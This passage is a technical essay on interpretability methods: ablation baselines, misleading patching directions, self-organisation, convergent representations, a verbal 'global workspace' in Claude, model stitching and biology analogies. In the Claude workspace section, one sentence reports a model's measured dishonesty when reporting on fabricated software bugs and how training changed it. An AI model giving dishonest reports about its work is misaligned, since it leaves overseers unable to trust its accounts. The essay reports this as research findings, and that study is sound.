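| Zero | 10 | Lowers the score by 8 |
| Average, 10 | 0 | Raises the score by 2 |
| Resampled, 8 or 12 | 2 | None |

Each result is correct, but they measure different effects. The component never outputs 0 or 10 in normal use, so the first two replacements put the later neurons in an abnormal state. Resampling uses only normal values, and it shows that the score doesn't depend on which of its two normal values the component outputs. But resampling would not detect a component whose output is the same on every prompt, even if the whole network relied on it. Roux's experiments on frog embryos had a similar problem, because the outcome depended on whether the dead cell stayed attached.

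When researchers replace a component's output to learn what the component does, they should report what they replaced it with and try at least one alternative, to check whether the result depends on that choice. If the conclusion changes, they have to explain why before saying what the component does.

### Misleading directions

Researchers often want to replace only one direction in a component's activations, not all of them. In activation patching, they run a network on one input, save some activations and insert them while the network processes another input. If h and h′ are the activations on the two inputs, patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

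h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

If this changes the output as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents the relevant information along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x by way of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

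In a network that outputs its input x, the three hidden units are x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the output ignores the first and the second is always zero. When x = 1, patching in activations from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for x = 5. The patch works without changing the third unit because it uses the change in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

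Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model has to identify whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening phrase. They trained one direction to carry this information in the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the running total after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

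| Patched part | Neurons in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later computation | 14% | 128% |

For the running total, the last row shows the effect of only the part of the direction that the name mover heads can use. That part works almost as well as the whole direction, while the direction in layer 8 loses most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the weights of layer 8 with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect.

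Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test in the last row can reject a correct explanation. In the small network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full change, but it does so for the misleading direction too, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in that network.

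Wu and colleagues also note that patching the direction in layer 8 made GPT-2 give the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think this standard is too strict for one component, because three components with the same effect would together change the answer.

The objection weakens the evidence in the last row, but the other comparisons don't depend on it. Patching all the neurons in layer 8 had almost no effect. The layer could still contain two copies of the information whose effects cancel, though Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely. The result with random weights is harder to dismiss, because those weights had learned nothing about names.

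### Information that the network does not use

A successful probe shows only that information is present. In the small copying network, a probe could read x perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues write that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations, but caution that drawing conclusions from this information still requires care.

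Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by erasing it, but any erasure may damage the network. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) controls for this in experiments on how language models explain their own answers. It compares erasing the direction associated with a cue in the prompt with erasing a direction obtained from shuffled labels, which should have no particular connection to the cue. Erasing the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect of erasing the cue direction, with edits of similar size. Most of the apparent effect was therefore not specific to the cue. A comparison with random directions would not have been strict enough to reveal this.

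### Tests in order

No single check deals with all these errors. A sensible order is to start with the test that can reject a false pattern most cheaply:

1. Compare the result with a null baseline. Repeat the whole analysis on randomised networks, shuffled labels or both. This rules out patterns that come from the method, the input text or the untrained architecture. If the result fails here, the later tests are hardly worth doing.
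2. Predict something new. Before looking, say how the part should respond to inputs that played no role in finding it. This rules out labels that fit only the examples that suggested them. Cammarata's V-shape explanation passed a test of this kind when the neuron responded to flames.
3. Intervene selectively. Change the part, and check that the expected behaviour changes while others don't. Use more than one replacement value, and compare the effect with equally large changes elsewhere. This rules out information that the network doesn't use, as well as general damage. If nothing changes, remove likely backups too, since self-repair can hide a part's role.
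4. Use a second, independent method. This rules out results that depend on the assumptions of one technique. The methods have to be really different, unlike ablation and a slight reduction of the same output.
5. Try the method on a planted case. Build a network that contains the kind of structure in question, and count what the method finds, misses and invents. This rules out a method that could not have recognised the structure. It also makes negative results informative, because a failure to find modules means little if the method misses them where they are known to exist.

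## When is it justified to say that a network organised itself?

A pattern that passes the tests for real organisation, and that nobody designed, can still come almost entirely from the data or from the way the designers connected the parts. The lack of a designer is therefore not enough to justify saying that the network organised itself. The answer also depends on what the phrase means, and according to one well-known argument, nothing ever organises itself.

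### Ashby's argument

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought the term "self-organizing" into scientific use. Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, asked whether a machine could follow fixed laws and still spontaneously change its own internal organisation. Fifteen years later, Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that strictly speaking no system can. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*:

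1. A system's organisation is the rule that takes its present state to its next state.
2. To organise itself, the system would have to change this rule.
3. If the change depends only on the system's own state, the complete rule already includes that dependence, so it has not changed.
4. If the change depends on something outside, the system has not organised itself.
5. If the outside thing counts as part of the system, step 3 applies again.

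For example, suppose a network with a single weight, w, multiplies its input by w and is trained on data in which each output is three times the input. With a loss of (w − 3)² and a step size of ¼, each step of gradient descent changes the weight to w − ½(w − 3). Starting from 0, w becomes 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3. The network's rule has changed from "multiply by 0" to "multiply by 3", but the 3 came from the data. The rule for updating w stayed the same, so the network and its training procedure, taken together, did not change their organisation.

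*More on self-organisation varieties* quotes Ashby as allowing that a machine S can appear to organise itself when it is coupled to another machine, x. S then organises itself within the whole, S + x. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, Ashby therefore applied the term "self-organising" to an organism together with its environment. For a trained network, x includes the data, the loss and the optimiser.

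The argument follows from Ashby's definition of organisation, but Shalizi doubts that most people use "self-organisation" in that sense. The argument is useful in practice because it requires anyone who claims that a network organised itself to say what counts as the system.

### Definitions that a network might meet

Shalizi's *Self-Organization* (1997) defines a system as self-organising if it tends to become more organised when left to itself. He measures organisation by complexity, the amount of information needed to predict what the system will do next. A system therefore organises itself if its complexity rises while its inputs are constant or purely random.

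A language model in training does not meet that condition, because the text it learns from is highly structured. Mordvintsev's cellular automaton meets it while growing a lizard from one cell, since the only input is the random choice of which cells update. But the cells' rule was learned from a picture of a lizard, so the system does not meet the condition during training. Shalizi admits he has only a vague idea of how to tell self-organisation from organisation by something else, and mentions learning and the development of embryos as examples of the problem.

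In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen examine another common definition of self-organisation, an increase in order that no external agent imposes. They measure disorder by entropy and show that whether entropy rises or falls can depend on how an observer describes the system. In their example, the probabilities of four states, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

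| Description | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| a₁ grouped with a₂, b₁ with b₂ | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| a₁ grouped with b₁, a₂ with b₂ | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Order increases in only one of the three descriptions. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that an observer can describe any changing system as self-organising, so the term refers to a way of modelling systems, not to a special class of them. Researchers can likewise choose to describe a network by its neurons or by directions, so they should make that choice before checking whether order has increased. Gershenson and Heylighen favour the description that makes the system's behaviour easiest to predict.

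Under one definition of self-organisation, an artificial system's structure and function should come from interactions between its parts, and nobody should explicitly design its purpose. People choose a language model's purpose, which is to predict the next token, but nobody chose to have attention heads form an induction circuit.

The claim that a network organised itself is defensible when it is about a particular structure, not the whole network. The claim means that the structure arose during training through the interaction of the network's parts, without the designers or the data specifying it part by part. The designers' choices may still have made the structure likely. To find out how much they did, researchers have to change those choices and train the network again.

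### Turning the four sources into controls

A researcher can run a control for the architecture, the data, the initial weights or the training process by changing that one factor, retraining the network and repeating the measurement. In an invented example, a network learns to name animals and vehicles in photographs. The researcher uses Saha and colleagues' double dissociation index to measure how far the network can lose accuracy on one kind of photograph while keeping it on the other.

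| Change | Index, removing neurons | Index, removing directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Twenty new seeds | 0.36 to 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| New photographs of the same things | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Labels shuffled among the photographs | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A different activation function | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| New objective: is the photograph upside down? | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The separation depends on the naming task and on labels that fit the pictures, but not on a lucky seed or particular photographs. The activation function affects whether the two functions have separate neurons, but has little effect on whether they are separable at all. Saha and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. The researcher may conclude that learning to name these things produces the separation in this type of network. The researcher tested only one architecture, changing nothing in it but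 the activation function, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

Removing either the labels or the objective removes nearly all of the separation. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the credit between them by percentage, because the two shares would add up to almost 200%.

The changed networks also have to learn their tasks, because a network that has learned nothing will lack the structure whatever was changed. A network trained on fully shuffled labels can only memorise them. A milder control would shuffle the labels within the animals and within the vehicles, but not between the two groups. If the separation survived, the broad distinction between animals and vehicles would be enough to produce it.

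The number of seeds matters too. If a structure forms in only half of all training runs, it will still appear in all four of four runs about 6% of the time. It would be unlikely to appear in all twenty of twenty runs unless it forms in at least 86% of runs. Baker and colleagues found that the heads of the induction circuit stood out in all four of their models, which is encouraging, but four models are too few to rule out frequent exceptions. The circuit also depends on the data, as Wang and Murfet's re-weighting showed.

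### Faces and objects in one network

The human brain has regions that specialise in recognising faces. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They trained some image networks to recognise faces and others to recognise objects, and each kind did poorly at the other's task. When they trained networks on both tasks, the networks divided into separate systems for faces and objects.

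Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." The evidence that the network still divided face recognition from object recognition comes from removing units. Removing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing were general, and only the final stages relied on parts dedicated to faces.

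The comparison networks suggest that the division may form because features learned for objects are of little use for telling faces apart, so a network gains little by using them for both tasks. Dobs and colleagues also found that other visual categories separated to varying degrees, so training on two tasks does not automatically produce the same division. *A tale of two lexica* draws a similar conclusion from networks that learned to represent words for different purposes.

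However, the face and object tasks also use different pictures, so the network might separate them partly because faces and objects look different. Training on two tasks that use the same pictures would remove that explanation. Saha and colleagues did this with their motion-and-colour networks and found that the two functions were separable, though only at the linear level.

A network's capacity may also matter. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that a modular structure did not generally guarantee specialised functions in small networks. Specialisation arose only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network's resources were tightly limited. This held for several architectures. If it also holds for large image networks, making a network bigger could weaken the division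 between faces and objects even if the data stayed the same.

Another control is to test an untrained network. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, and compared its responses to faces and to 15 other classes of image. Some units still responded selectively to faces, so a unit's preference for faces is not enough to show that training organised anything. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier evidence that random networks can support some image classification and help reconstruct corrupted pictures.

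A unit that responds more to faces than to chairs may not help distinguish one face from another. Face-preferring units in random networks do not explain Dobs and colleagues' result, which concerns what the network loses when units are removed. The face system might still tend to form around units that preferred faces before training. Researchers could test this by recording each unit's preference before training and then following the units through checkpoints.

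Kanwisher takes the result to show that separate systems are "what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows that optimisation can lead to separate systems, but not that they are better than shared ones. Leavitt and Morcos trained classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond to a single class, and some did just as well as without the penalty. A similar test would penalise the separation of faces and objects during training and measure whether accuracy falls. The division still meets the narrower standard for self-organisation reasonably well, because nothing in the design assigned any unit to faces, although people chose the two tasks and labelled the pictures.

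### Similar structure in separately trained networks

If networks that start from different random weights end up with the same structure, that structure may reflect something about the task, or even about the world. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with the same architecture but different initial weights. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of units often covered the same small set of directions in different networks, although the individual units did not match.

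A simple linear network shows how this can happen. An encoder E compresses an input x into a short list Ex, and a decoder D turns it back into DEx. For any reversible matrix A, a network with encoder AE and decoder DA⁻¹ gives the same output:

DA⁻¹AEx = DEx

The loss is therefore the same for every choice of A, and the initial weights help determine which A the network learns. But the best reconstruction keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so two such networks will keep the same directions but have different units. They share those directions because of the data and the narrow middle of the architecture, which were the same for both networks from the start.

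*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader suggestion that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that larger and more capable models increasingly represent the same items as similar, even when one model processes pictures and the other processes text. The agreement was still low. When the researchers compared the nearest neighbours of pictures in vision models with those of the matching captions in language models, the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1.

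A later test, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that the usual similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth even when there is no real agreement. Correcting for this with a null baseline of shuffled pairings removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

The remaining agreement between models still has to be explained. A picture and its caption describe the same scene, so models trained on pictures and models trained on captions partly share a source. Most of the models also use similar architectures and optimisers. Training very different architectures on the same data, and the same architecture on different data, would help to separate these causes. McCoy and colleagues ran a small test of the first kind by comparing four architectures, and their results suggest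 that the task mattered more than the architecture.

### The workspace in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make one of the most ambitious claims about undesigned organisation. They report that a small part of the activity in Claude, Anthropic's language model, can be put into words, changes on instruction and carries the intermediate steps of reasoning, while most processing happens outside it. They compare this part with the global workspace in neuroscience, where the theory is that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

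They find this part with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the running total h would affect the final running total, and average the result over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final total into token scores gives one direction for each token. Activity along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The "J-space" contains whatever can be built by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

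The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed to 6. On 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

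To check that the J-space was special, Gurnee and colleagues also found representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

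Other abilities did not depend on it. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The dissociation runs in only one direction, so reasoning might be easier to disturb than fluent writing. But general fragility would not explain why the wrong answers were the ones expected from the swap.

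A more serious worry is that the lens can only find directions linked to single tokens, so it was bound to find a workspace made of words. One experiment avoids this problem by measuring the activations without the lens. The researchers fed in mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, where the workspace also seems to begin, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

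There is therefore good evidence that this organisation is real, but much less about what produced it. Gurnee and colleagues tested one possible source by comparing the finished model with its base model, which had been trained only to predict text. The base model already had the workspace, but later training to act as an assistant changed what appeared in it. When told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the finished model had "damn" among its most active words in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model.

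The comparison shows that training as an assistant is not necessary to produce the workspace. The researchers go further and conclude that next-token prediction alone is sufficient, but it was always combined with a transformer and a huge amount of human writing, and either might be essential.

The transformer architecture is an especially plausible source of the organisation, because its running total and attention heads already provide a channel for broadcasting. But nobody specified that the model would favour a small part of this channel. In the middle layers, the blocks of neurons amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. When the researchers removed the 1% of heads in those layers that seemed best at relaying J-space content, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Removing random heads from the same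 layers did not lower it.

The training data could explain why the workspace is verbal, since human writing is full of people reasoning in words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that it is verbal because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a network trained to control a robot's movements should have a less verbal workspace.

They also showed that training data can change what enters the workspace. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" became more active in its J-space. Removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22. This is strong evidence about the contents of the workspace, but it does not explain why the workspace exists.

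The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities to the human workspace, but a resemblance to the brain does not show where the structure came from. The Claude models that share it all come from one company, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of seed, data and architecture. Gurnee and colleagues do not know when the workspace appears in pretraining, whether it forms gradually, or how it depends on the model's size. The evidence so far justifies saying that the workspace arose in pretraining without anyone designing it. To justify saying that the model organised itself, even in the narrower sense, researchers would need to train smaller models with different seeds, texts and architectures and see which of them develop a workspace.

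## How far do the comparisons with embryos, regeneration and evolution hold?

Chris Olah, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), likens people who look inside neural networks to the first anatomists. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet compare training to the development of an embryo, and Naomi Saphra compares it to evolution. Each comparison holds in some respects, but a conclusion drawn from it may depend on respects in which it fails.

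The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to check this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), she laid out an analogy as a table with one column for the familiar system and one for the less familiar system. The entries fall into three groups, whose names go back to John Maynard Keynes:

- The positive analogy consists of the known similarities.
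- The negative analogy consists of the known differences.
- The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other.

The neutral analogy is useful because it suggests what to test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. A long list of similarities is not enough, because Hesse also required that the known similarities be causally related to the inferred feature and that the two systems not differ in anything essential.

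### Embryo, population and network

| | Embryo | Evolving population | Network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A fertilised egg with inherited genes and some internal differences | Organisms that can already survive and reproduce | A chosen architecture with random weights |
| Source of information | Genes, the contents of the egg and the surroundings | The environment, through which organisms leave more offspring | The training data and the loss |
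| Feedback | Signals from other cells and the surroundings | Survival and reproduction of whole organisms | A separate correction for every weight |
| Units | Cells that divide, move and die | Organisms and their genes | Weights, usually fixed in number |
| Inheritance | Cells pass their genes and much of their state to daughter cells | Offspring inherit genes, with some mutations | Each step starts from the weights the last one left |

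The largest difference is in the feedback. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, so its output is uvx. If the right answer is t and the loss is (uvx − t)², the slope for the first weight is

∂L/∂u = 2(uvx − t) · v · x

With x = 1, u = 1, v = 2 and t = 3, the slope is −4, so gradient descent raises u. If v were −2, the slope would be 20 and gradient descent would lower u. The correction to an early weight therefore depends on the error in the output and on the weights between that early weight and the output.

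An embryonic cell responds to the chemicals, contacts and forces around it. It receives no correction based on its share of any error in the finished animal. Natural selection depends on how well the whole organism does, but it gives one outcome per organism, with no separate correction for each gene.

This difference matters only for some questions. Driesch and Turing wanted to know how parts that respond only to local conditions can form a whole. Gradient descent avoids that problem, so self-organisation in embryos is little evidence that networks organise themselves in the same way. But a researcher can still ask whether a finished part works in new surroundings, regardless of how it got its function.

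In Mordvintsev's cellular automaton, training shapes the rule the cells follow, roughly as evolution shapes genes. The cells then use local signals to grow a picture, as an embryo's cells use them to form a body.

### Embryo experiments on networks

Most of the classic experiments have a counterpart in networks, although the match is rarely exact.

| Experiment on animals | Closest counterpart in networks | Main difference |
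|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a limb | Ablating a component | With fixed weights, nothing can grow back |
| Killing one cell and leaving it in place | Replacing a component's output with zero or an average | The researcher chooses what the "dead" part outputs |
| Separating the first two cells | Running one circuit alone | The separated cell goes on developing, but the circuit usually does not |
| Squeezing an egg while it divides | Holding some activations fixed during training | The researcher can choose exactly which activations to hold |
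| Grafting tissue into another embryo | Joining parts of two networks | The graft goes on developing, but the joined parts usually stay fixed |

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a way to hold activations fixed throughout training and calls it "artificial optogenetics", after a technique that uses light to switch neurons on or off. Holding one part of a circuit fixed while the rest trains can show whether that part's development affects the development of the others, whereas comparing checkpoints shows only which parts develop together.

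### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching is the best-developed counterpart of grafting. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it as follows:

1. Train two networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Connect the first layers of B to the remaining layers of A, with a simple new layer, the stitch, between them.
3. Train only the stitch.
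4. Compare the error of the combined network with A's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The stitch is necessary because two networks can do the same thing with their neurons in a different order. If neuron 1 in B does the job of neuron 2 in A, connecting the networks directly would fail even if they were otherwise identical. But a powerful stitch could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues kept it simple and checked that stitching in the first layers of an untrained network gave a high penalty.

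For image classifiers trained from different random weights, the penalty was close to zero at every layer and never more than about 3 percentage points. Combining a network trained with labels and one trained without them gave a penalty of up to about 5 points. The early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a ten-class classifier as that classifier's own early layers.

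Stitching also showed that layers in the middle of a network got much worse with less training data, while the first few did not. Bansal and colleagues therefore predicted that some layers would need only a small sample. They trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's.

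They concluded that such networks have essentially the same internal representations, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed the output of late layers in one network into much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy, although those earlier layers would normally receive quite different input. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that even the top layers of a randomly initialised network could use features from a trained one, with a relative drop in accuracy of only 3%.

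Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went furthest. They joined a network that had learned only background colours to one that had learned only the shapes of digits. On pictures in which each digit had its own colour, the combination did better than the shape network alone. In another test, they fed random noise, with one cluster of noise per class, into a classifier of photographs:

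| Where the noise entered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the first block of layers | 4.8% |
| Before the second | 4.1% |
| Before the third | 96.6% |
| Before the fourth or later | 100% |

The intact classifier is 76.1% accurate on real photographs. The noise contained no information about photographs, so the classifier's success with the noise cannot be evidence of shared information. Smith and colleagues think stitching worked because the clusters were well separated, so a simple stitch could send each one to a region the classifier already gave its own label. Accuracy fell when they made the clusters overlap more. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the problem and proposes a version of the method that also considers which changes to the input each network ignores.

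A low penalty therefore shows that the later layers can use what they receive after a simple transformation, but not that the two networks represent the same things. Spemann and Mangold's graft calls for similar caution, because the host tissue may have supplied much of the second body's detail. A high penalty is also ambiguous, since training may have failed to find a suitable stitch.

### Transplanting smaller parts

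Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, moved a single attention head between two stages of the same network's training. They used the name task, in which the right answer is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance on it. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts. Some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, while the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive.

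Dahiya and Blondin copied only the suppressing head's final weights into the early model. As a control, they instead copied eight heads chosen at random, excluding the suppressing head and the twenty that contributed most directly to the right name. The table shows how much of the difference between the early and final models' average margins each transplant removed.

| Model | Accuracy after transplanting the suppressing head | Difference removed by the suppressing head | Difference removed by eight other heads |
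|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 68.7% | 35% | −5% |
| 410 million | 89.3% | 68% | 11% |
| 1 billion | 81.0% | 41% | 6% |

Much of the head's function evidently moved with its weights. In the smallest model, multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head had also learned to do something new. The transplant needed no stitch, presumably because both checkpoints came from the same training run and represented names in similar ways.

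The head's effect still depended on other heads. Transplanting eight heads that promote the right name along with it increased the share removed from 68% to 88% in the 410-million-parameter model. A part of the computation can also change from harmful to helpful during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the smallest model's running total at the second "John" with random numbers, the margin rose by 0.92 in the early model but fell by 4.13 in the final one.

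Transplants between separately trained networks can fail because the parts encode information differently. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained some copies of GPT-2 small on simple English stories and others on computer code, then measured how well their activations predicted brain activity in people reading sentences. At one of its later blocks, the English model's predictions had a correlation of 0.114 with the recordings. Replacing all twelve blocks of a code model with the English ones gave only about 0.07 in three cases and −0.01 in the fourth. When Parra also transplanted the English embeddings, the first four blocks were enough to reach 0.114.

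The English blocks therefore worked only with inputs in a form they could use. But Parra did not use a stitch, so the failures don't show whether the code models' embeddings lacked the necessary information or represented it differently.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained transformers first on patterns from cellular automata and then on other data, such as web text. The transferred weights kept learning in the second stage, much as a graft keeps developing in an embryo. To find out which weights carried over the benefit of the first stage, the researchers reset some of them to random values before the second. Resetting the attention heads removed the most benefit. Keeping the blocks of neurons and the normalisation layers helped only when the new data resembled the old, and made the models worse at web text. Some parts therefore adapt to new data more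 easily than others.

### Waddington's landscape

Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, each leading to a different cell type. The picture resembles a loss landscape, in which each position is a setting of the weights, the height is the loss, and training moves downhill.

The two landscapes have different foundations. A loss landscape is exact, because every setting of the weights has a loss. *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) explains that Waddington drew his intuitively, without a clear mathematical idea. One way to make it precise is to start from the rate at which some quantity x changes, dx/dt = f(x), and define the height as

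V = −∫ f(x) dx

For f(x) = x − x³, this gives V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at x = 1 and x = −1 and a ridge at 0. A cell that starts slightly to one side of the ridge ends up in the valley on that side.

With two or more quantities, such a surface may not exist. If the quantities always moved straight downhill, the effect of X on the rate of change of Y would have to equal the effect of Y on the rate of change of X. In Turing's model the activator promotes the inhibitor, while the inhibitor suppresses the activator, so the two effects have opposite signs. In gradient descent the surface always exists, because the researcher starts with it and derives the movement from it.

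*The physics of epigenetics* (2015) adds that the image of a rolling ball wrongly suggests a fixed landscape. Changes in gene activity and in signals between cells can alter it while a cell develops. A network's landscape is fixed only while the data and the objective stay the same.

In Waddington's picture, separate valleys lead to different types of cell, but in a loss landscape, even networks in the same valley can work differently inside, because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, the presenter says that Murfet calls the usual drawings of smooth valleys "maximally misleading" for this reason.

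The comparison works better for some small networks. *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (2023) finds that, in networks that store patterns as memories, learning proceeds through a sequence of splits, much like Waddington's branching valleys. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers also match the comparison in one respect, since copies that separated early in training ended in different regions and copies that separated later did not. But that experiment came from research on pruning and was not based on Waddington's work.

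### Predictions and false leads

Some comparisons with biology have suggested useful methods. Geneticists simplify networks of genes by looking for motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of connection. Olah reports that a motif can simplify some circuits in image classifiers by as much as 50 times. But the geneticists' standard methods are hard to apply to neural networks, because they assume that most pairs of genes aren't directly connected, while neurons in adjacent layers usually are.

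Olah also compares features that recur in separately trained networks with convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins. This is a reason to look for the same features in many networks, although a shared architecture and similar data could also produce them. Olah also suggests, with low confidence, that features compete like species. Many neurons start to detect the same thing early in training, then one does it best and the others take on different functions. Researchers could test this by tracking the neurons across checkpoints.

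Saphra's comparison with evolution also leads to the testable idea that a part may be important early in training and useless later. The experiments on neurons that respond to a single class partly support this, though researchers could have thought of removing neurons at different times without the comparison.

The comparison with embryos encouraged Hoogland and Murfet to look for stages of training, though the tools for finding them came from mathematics. If a network passes through far fewer stages than it has weights, the stages could be easier to explain. Murfet says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that clear transitions appear in small systems, but that nobody expects hundreds of clear steps in large models. The neat stages of embryology may therefore be a poor guide to large models.

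An analogy can also mislead research. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, and searched the spectra for the same kinds of pattern. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. The analogy with regeneration has been similarly misleading for networks with fixed weights. The name "Hydra effect" suggests that damage activates a replacement. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, however, most of the parts that seemed to respond to the damage had already been opposing the damaged part, so a researcher looking only for replacements would have missed them.
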